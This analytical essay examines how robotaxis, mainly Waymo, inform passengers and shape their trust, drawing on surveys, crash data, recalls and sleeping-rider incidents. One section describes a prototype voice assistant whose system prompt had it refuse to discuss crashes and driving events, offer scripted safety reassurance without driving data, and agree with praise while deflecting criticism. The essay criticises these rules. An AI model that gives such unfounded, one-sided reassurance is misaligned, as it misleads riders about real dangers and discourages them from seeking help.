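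## What robotaxis tell their passengers, and how passengers respond

Robotaxi companies carry paying passengers who can't take over the driving. Waymo lets anyone with its app hail a driverless car in more than ten US cities. Its riders get several of the channels described so far, including a picture of what the car has detected, a talking assistant and a button that makes the car pull over.

### Inside a Waymo

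Jane Manchun Wong reverse-engineered Waymo's app and published a detailed list of the passenger controls in December 2025, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. Screens in the front and back of the car show the arrival time, a route map and a 3D view of what the car has detected. Riders can use the screens to start the trip, change the temperature or music, and call a human support agent.

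The rider can also ask the car to pull over, which takes three taps to open the cabin controls, select "Pull over" and confirm. The rider can still cancel afterwards. These steps prevent accidental stops but delay the rider in an emergency, and people in the stop-button experiments already tended to press too late. To change the destination, riders have to use the phone app.

A Waymo rider can therefore find out where the car is going and can compare the 3D view with the street to learn some of what the car has detected. Wong lists no control that gives the reason for a manoeuvre or shows how confident the car is.

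Waymo redesigned the screens for its new ride-hailing vehicle, the Ojai. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, from July 2026, the car has three screens, and what they show depends on which seats are occupied. A lone rider in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other two screens may show a simple trip summary. Riders can choose Calm Mode, which dims the screen and shows only minimal trip information. This should suit someone who wants to rest, but a rider who never sees what the car has detected can't notice when it misses something.

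Other services offer similar controls. Zoox passengers can reach a support agent with an emergency call button above their seats, on the screen or in the app. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) took 22 rides and interviewed 18 riders to study Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, which run large robotaxi services in China. In these services, passengers typically unlock the car by Bluetooth, through the app or by entering the last digits of their phone number, then fasten their seat belts and tell the car to start. The screen shows the route and remaining time, and some cars accept voice commands for the music or temperature. Before passengers get out, the car warns them about surrounding traffic.

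Not all Chinese robotaxis enforce their own safety messages. A researcher noted that one car kept reminding them to fasten their seat belt but drove off before they had done so. Other robotaxis wait until the belt is fastened. A passenger in the car that drove off could reasonably conclude that the belt is optional.

### An assistant without driving data

The Ojai also has a voice assistant, still in beta, based on Google's Gemini AI model. Riders press an icon to talk to it, and can ask it to cool the cabin, recommend a coffee shop or explain the history of a monument. Waymo compares the assistant to a helpful passenger, and Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes it as entirely independent of Waymo's driving system, the Waymo Driver.

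The assistant can pass on a spoken request to pull over, but it otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data. If the car brakes hard and a rider asks why, the assistant has no information about whether the car detected a cyclist, a red light or something that wasn't there. It has less information than the least-connected character in Hardin's scheme, which bases its guesses on what the car does.

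Keeping the assistant separate from the driving system has some advantages. Riders can't talk the assistant into making the car drive more aggressively, which was one of Hardin's worries. An assistant that says it doesn't know also avoids giving a false reason, and in the experiments on explanation errors, wrong explanations greatly reduced people's confidence in the car. But the assistant can't answer the questions that would tell riders most about the car's driving.

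The assistant could still teach riders about the car in general. Waymo lists "Waymo education" as one of the assistant's uses, and this might include how the sensors work or what weather the service operates in.

### The prototype's answers to worried riders

What the assistant says about safety depends partly on its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a language model before anyone talks to it. Wong found a system prompt of more than 1,200 lines for an unreleased version. Waymo has not published the released assistant's instructions, but they differ in at least one way, because the prototype couldn't request a pull-over and had to direct riders to the button. In response to Wong's discovery, Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina said the features "may or may not come to our rider experience". The prototype is therefore evidence of an approach Waymo considered, not of what riders hear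 today.

These instructions required the assistant to keep its identity separate from the Waymo Driver. If a rider asked how it saw the road, it had to say that the Waymo Driver uses cameras and lidar, not that "I" do. This should reduce confusion between the assistant and the driving software, though a rider may not realise from the wording that the assistant has no information about what the car has detected.

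The instructions also banned the assistant from explaining, confirming, denying or commenting on specific driving events. The ban covered what the car had just done, accidents, videos and news reports. After declining to comment, the assistant had to move straight to a general statement about safety. A separate rule covered riders who were nervous rather than critical.

| What the rider brings up | What the assistant had to do |
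|---|---|
| The ride is really smooth | Welcome the compliment and add that the Waymo Driver is designed for a smooth and safe journey |
| Something seems close | Acknowledge the feeling and add that the Waymo Driver is designed to keep a safe distance |
| A video of a Waymo hitting something | Decline to discuss it and say that Waymo puts safety first |
| A wish to go faster | Say that it can't control the speed and that the Waymo Driver ensures a safe and smooth ride |

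The assistant gives much the same assurance whether the rider has praised the car, been frightened by it or read about a crash. In Lee and See's terms, most of these sentences describe the car's purpose but not its performance. For example, a badly flawed car could still have been "designed with safety as its top priority".

The answer for nervous riders makes a stronger claim, that the Waymo Driver "sees all around the vehicle". Sensors that cover every direction may still miss a child behind a parked van. A rider who has just noticed someone very close to the car is asking about that person at that moment, and the assistant has no data about either.

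Under the rules, the assistant also agreed with riders who complimented the driving, but told riders who questioned the driving that it couldn't analyse specific events. If riders took these responses seriously, their trust would rise after good driving but hardly fall after bad driving.

### Reassurance and its alternatives

Waymo has not explained why it wrote the rules this way, but some of the likely reasons are good ones. An assistant without driving data would have to make up an explanation for a sudden stop. If it speculated about a crash, it might blame the wrong person, and lawyers could quote it later. A frightened rider might get out into traffic or have the car pull over needlessly, even though most frightening moments in a car with a good record are harmless. Waymo also has a commercial reason, since calm riders are more likely to book again.

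The assistant is right not to explain the braking when it lacks the data to do so. But it shouldn't then reassure the passenger, because without that data it also can't determine whether all is well. The lack of data also doesn't justify refusing to discuss published news. The prototype could answer general questions and use external search, so it could presumably have found and summarized an official recall notice.

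Suppose riders tell the assistant they are worried 1,000 times, and the car is making a real mistake in five of those cases. Calming riders with the scripted answer would be appropriate in the other 995, but in those five it might discourage someone from calling support or asking the car to pull over. If riders can do little to help in those five cases, the comfort may outweigh the lost warnings. But some mistakes leave plenty of time to act. A passenger who saw the car enter a lane behind a row of traffic cones could call an agent while the car was still moving.

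Waymo could get much of the benefit of comforting riders without hiding the uncertainty. Its assistant might say that it can't tell what the car has just detected, that serious crashes are rare, and that the rider can see the car's view on the screen or ask to pull over. It could also offer to make that request for the rider. This answer would give a nervous rider a true reason to relax and something to do if the danger was real. It might also alarm some riders who would have preferred simple comfort, and nobody seems to have compared the two answers in a real robotaxi.

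Emotional warmth may not be necessary for passengers to trust a robotaxi. Deng and He cite a scenario-based survey by Liu et al. in which riders reported the most trust in robotaxis that offered the least emotional engagement. But they also cite a virtual reality experiment in which adding a human avatar to text and audio increased trust, so the evidence is as mixed here as it was for voices and faces in general.

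### Wary residents and a good crash record

Few residents of Los Angeles County use robotaxis. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 of them between February and May 2026. Only 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year, while 28% had used a service such as Uber or Lyft (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

In the survey, only 9% of residents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport. But 23% rated them safe or very safe from harassment or crime, against 17% for rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. Residents thought that removing the driver increased the danger of crashes but reduced the danger of harassment or crime, so they were evidently not just expressing a general dislike of robotaxis.

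Waymo publishes crash rates that can be used to judge the first answer. The figures below cover 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, and include crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.06 | 1.11 |
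| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had 0.91 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.42 for human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo extended the comparison to more than 270 million miles and reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

At the rates in the table, a five-mile Waymo ride has about a 1 in 280,000 chance of a crash that injures anyone, inside or outside the car, compared with about 1 in 51,000 for a human driver. A resident who thinks an ordinary Waymo ride is more dangerous than a ride with an average human driver trusts the car too little.

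The survey can't show how many people distrust the technology itself. The 91% who didn't rate driverless cars safe may include people with no opinion, and the researchers note that residents might instead distrust how other drivers react to the cars. A passenger deciding whether to ride can mostly ignore this distinction, because Waymo's crash figures include crashes that other drivers caused. But it is important to a designer, because a better display of what the car has detected won't reassure someone who is worried about the driver behind.

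In its crash comparison, Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 73%, which is still large. A bigger problem for passengers choosing between Waymo and Uber is that the benchmark covers drivers in general, not ride-hailing drivers. Waymo has found no public data that would allow a comparison with ride-hailing drivers.

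The benchmark also excludes freeways, and analysts cited in Quartz (2026) observe that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The record is strong evidence about the streets where Waymo collected it, but weaker for other roads.

Surveys elsewhere mostly measure how people feel about cars that few of them have tried. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable too, though they tended to believe that driverless cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. These views are compatible because discomfort is not a prediction about safety.

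Attitudes and willingness to ride can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of the brand declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Perhaps people who read bad news about Waymo also learned that it had started operating in their city.

### What regular riders go by

Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi riders aged 19 to 29, who had taken anywhere from one ride to more than 100. Low prices were a major reason for riding. One rider paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that might have cost 30 in an ordinary taxi. Others rode out of curiosity or because a friend had recommended it. Booking a cheap ride shows that someone thinks the car is safe enough at that price, but not that they trust it more than a human driver.

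Participants disagreed sharply about safety. Some were anxious about having less control, or doubted that the designers had much experience of real driving. Others thought robotaxis were safer than human drivers because they obey the law, drive cautiously and don't get angry or look at a phone. These are sensible reasons to expect fewer crashes caused by distraction or aggression, but a rider can't infer from them how the car will respond to an unfamiliar obstacle.

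Riders praised the transparency of the route and fare, which they could check for themselves. They were less satisfied with information about delays and how the car was operating, and some didn't know what to do in an emergency. When asked what they wanted, they mentioned explanations, emergency support and entertainment. The researchers found similar gaps in emergency instructions on their own rides.

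Experience didn't always correct misunderstandings. Some participants assumed that the camera inside the car was used only for calls and did not record, but the researchers found that this was wrong. Regular riders may easily misunderstand the car's software too, since they can't see it.

All the participants had already chosen to ride in a robotaxi, so the sample excluded people too frightened to try one. Most had used Apollo Go, and the sample was young. The interviews are therefore a good source of reasons for trust and distrust, but they can't show how common each reason is.

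### Asleep on the back seat

Some passengers relax enough to fall asleep and don't wake up when the trip ends. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a man who fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

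Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a version of the same report, reports that only about 3% of them ended with a hospital trip. If the remote assistant can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, dispatchers have to treat the passenger as a possible heart attack victim. According to Austin officials, San Francisco had 250 of these incidents in 2025. The companies don't publish figures, so we don't know what share of rides lead to one.

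A driver who sleeps in a car with supervised automation relies on the system far more than its capability justifies. A robotaxi passenger, however, has no driving to do. Crashes happen on roughly one ride in 280,000, and staying awake could prevent few of them, because a passenger with a pull-over button usually can't react in time. It is therefore reasonable for passengers to trust the car's driving on ordinary streets enough to sleep.

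Falling asleep in a robotaxi may not reflect trust at all. Many of these passengers were probably drunk or exhausted, and people in that state also fall asleep in taxis whose drivers they know nothing about. Researchers would have to ask sleeping riders what they had expected to happen to find out whether they over-trusted the car. Riders who expected the car to wake them at their door trusted it too much to do that, even if they were right about its driving.

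A human taxi driver can shake a passenger awake, notice that they look ill and decide whether to call an ambulance. A robotaxi service does these jobs through cameras, speakers and a remote employee. Passengers need to judge this help separately from the car's driving. A sleeping passenger also can't fasten a seat belt they forgot, report that the car has gone somewhere unexpected or get out if it stops in a dangerous place.

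Kasendar rides in a Waymo four or five times a week and said the firefighters' visit made him even more likely to use it. That makes some sense, since he had learned somebody would notice if he stopped responding. He also said that human drivers are unpredictable, whereas he knows what to expect from a Waymo. The crash record supports his view of human drivers better than his view of Waymo. Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but few passengers would predict some of the cars' mistakes.

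### Closed lanes, floods and school buses

Recall documents list several of these mistakes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in December 2025, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early. In May 2026, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 cars because they could drive onto flooded roads (ABC7 News, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). Two more recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and traffic that police were directing by hand, covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

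| Situation | What some cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with flashing lights or its stop arm out | Stopped or began to stop, then moved off before the signals ended | Waymo updated the software by November 2025, and NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked |
| Flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed but did not always stop | Recall in May 2026 |
| Closed freeway lane | Entered it and kept driving | Recall in November 2026, with a remedy still in development |
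| Police hand signals | Did not stay stopped | Recall in November 2026 |

Days before the November recalls, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, gives the state's reasons. Three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

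Robotaxis have also caused trouble at emergency scenes. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer, not a remote agent, moved the car by driving it manually. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that this didn't significantly hinder the response. In July, NHTSA wrote to companies, saying that some driverless cars had been driving through emergency scenes and ignoring flares and traffic cones.

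These failures are compatible with an excellent crash record. The average rate combines ordinary and unusual driving:

average rate = (1 − *q*) × ordinary rate + *q* × unusual rate

Here *q* is the share of miles driven in unusual situations. Suppose *q* is 0.001 and Waymo's rate in ordinary driving is 0.60 injury crashes per million miles. If the overall rate is 0.71, the rate in unusual situations would be about 110 per million miles, or 28 times the average human rate. These values for *q* and the ordinary rate are hypothetical, and human drivers probably also do worse than usual around floods and roadworks. But the overall rate alone can't rule out a rate that high in unusual situations.

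The published figures show that Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At junctions, its cars were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have been in about 340. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 73 and 139.

The crash record also leaves out mistakes that hurt nobody. The recall notice about school buses listed no collisions, but a car that drives past a stop arm has still made a mistake, and a child might be crossing the next time. Injury counts measure how much harm the cars have done, but a passenger who wants to know whether the car can handle a school bus needs to know how often it meets one and how often it waits.

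Little in the ride would give passengers this information. A car that brakes smoothly for a school bus has detected something, and the bus probably appears on the screen, so a passenger would have good reason to relax just before the car made its mistake. Similarly, the software may detect water in the flooded lanes and slow down without stopping. In both cases, a display of what the car has detected would be accurate but would still encourage over-trust.

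Frequent riders are roughly like Ana, who expected the same success rate everywhere. Their high trust is appropriate for an ordinary trip across town. Many residents who have never ridden in a robotaxi trust the cars too little on such trips. But frequent riders' trust is too high when the car comes to a closed freeway lane or a police officer waving traffic through, and they may have taken hundreds of uneventful trips without encountering either.

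Waymo could tell riders about known weaknesses before a trip that might involve them. For example, before the California ban, the app could have asked freeway passengers to call support if the car passed cones into an empty lane. The company would have to keep such messages up to date, and announcing that it had fixed a fault could also mislead people. Waymo said its school bus update was fully in place by 17 November 2025. When NHTSA opened its investigation a year later, it noted that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.
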